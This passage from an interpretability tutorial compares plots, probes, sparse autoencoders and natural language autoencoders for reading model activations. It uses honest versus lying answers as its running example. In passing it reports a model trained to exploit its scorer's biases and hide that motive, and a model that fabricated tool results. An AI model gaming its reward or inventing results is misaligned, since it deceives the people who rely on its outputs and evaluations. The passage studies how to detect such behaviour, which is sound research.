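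The method produced graphs with branches and loops when applied to image classifiers and the language model BERT. In some of these graphs, classes that initially shared a node split into separate branches. TopoAct averages vectors that were close in activation space, whereas an activation atlas averages vectors that UMAP has placed together. The graph still depends on choices, including the number of ranges, their overlap and the distance at which two vectors count as close. If that distance is too large, honest and dishonest answers will merge into one node, even if they differ consistently.

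A plot may fail to show a pattern that is present in the activations. In a network trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, researchers found activations that seemed to represent the cheese's location. By changing these activations, they could send the mouse to other places, though less reliably than by moving the cheese itself. A later student project produced interactive tools for colouring the same network's activations. One tool coloured each activation vector by how far it lay along directions the user chose, and another by how close it was to vectors the user picked. The representation of the cheese did not appear in the resulting pictures.

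The tools' developer thought the tools were probably at fault, or perhaps the cheese's position in the maze being examined. They also wondered whether the clearer pictures came from a better technique or from wishful thinking. The earlier experiment is much stronger evidence, because changing the activations changed where the mouse went. Similarly, a map that mixes honest answers with lies wouldn't show that the model treats them alike.

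### Probes, sparse autoencoders and descriptions in words

| Method | Question it answers | What we need beforehand | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | Which states form groups, paths or outliers? | A choice of inputs, layer and token | The layout can exaggerate, hide or invent groups |
| Probe | Can we read this property from the activations? | Labelled examples | It may read something that merely goes with the label |
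| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned features are active? | A trained dictionary with a name for each feature | A name may be wrong, or a concept may have no feature |
| Natural language autoencoder | What might this vector represent, in words? | Two models trained for this network and layer | The description may contain invented claims |

A probe is the natural choice for the honesty question, because the researcher already has labels and wants to know about one property. It can use all the dimensions of the activation vectors, including those a map drops. But it won't reveal that the lies fall into three kinds unless someone looks for them.

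A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels in advance, but somebody has to name its features afterwards, usually by reading the inputs that activate them most. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a name can predict when a feature is active even if it describes only something correlated with the feature. The autoencoder may also have no feature for the concept we want. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. The sparse autoencoder for that model had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting those biases.

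Natural language autoencoders, mentioned earlier as a possible way to caption an atlas, avoid a fixed dictionary. If $\hat h$ is the vector that the second model rebuilds from the first model's description of $h$, their score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many vectors. It is the explained variance again, with text in place of two coordinates. The models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each vector, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, and raises it to 0.6–0.8.

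The descriptions can lead to testable predictions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its state mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

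The descriptions also contain many false statements about the model's input text, and further training didn't make these much rarer. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, advises reading for themes and confirming findings with other methods.

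Šekrst and Geld object more fundamentally that a description could let the second model rebuild a vector while being wrong about what the vector does, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Steering doesn't entirely answer this objection. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of a state in which Claude seemed to know that even numbers earned a reward, and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". Claude then gave more odd numbers, which they took as evidence that the description had captured its belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector added to steer Claude carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have reacted as it would to a prompt with the same information.

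Bazzani and Mossing's results support part of the objection. They found that a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, every measure of usefulness improved early in training. After that, the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* raises another common worry, that a model trained to describe activations may just rewrite the nearby text (text inversion). In our example, a description that mentions lying might only repeat the instruction to lie. But the descriptions seem to do more than repeat the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question,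 the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also applied the method to the invented results from the broken-tool tasks, where nobody had told the model to lie. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. But the scores varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

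In Anthropic's own test, an automated investigator looked for the hidden motive of the model that exploited scoring biases. It found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with these descriptions, compared with under 3% without them. The choice of layer matters here as much as it does for a plot. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring program's biases as such, but those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

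### When to start with a plot

A plot is the better first step when there are many states and nobody knows what to look for. With 100,000 unlabelled answers, a researcher can plot them all, open a few from each cluster, and find duplicates, formatting errors or an unexpected kind of reply, whereas a probe would need labels first. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. A plot can help researchers choose which vectors to describe, as long as they include some from the cluster borders and some picked at random.

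Plots are also better for showing how representations are arranged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method can't currently reveal the geometry of a model's representations. Descriptions of single vectors might mention Monday or Thursday, but they would give a reader no reason to suspect that the days form a circle.

The honesty question already has labels, so it makes more sense to start with the probe and plot the answers it misclassifies. If those answers form a separate group, reading them may reveal a kind of lie that the original questions left out.
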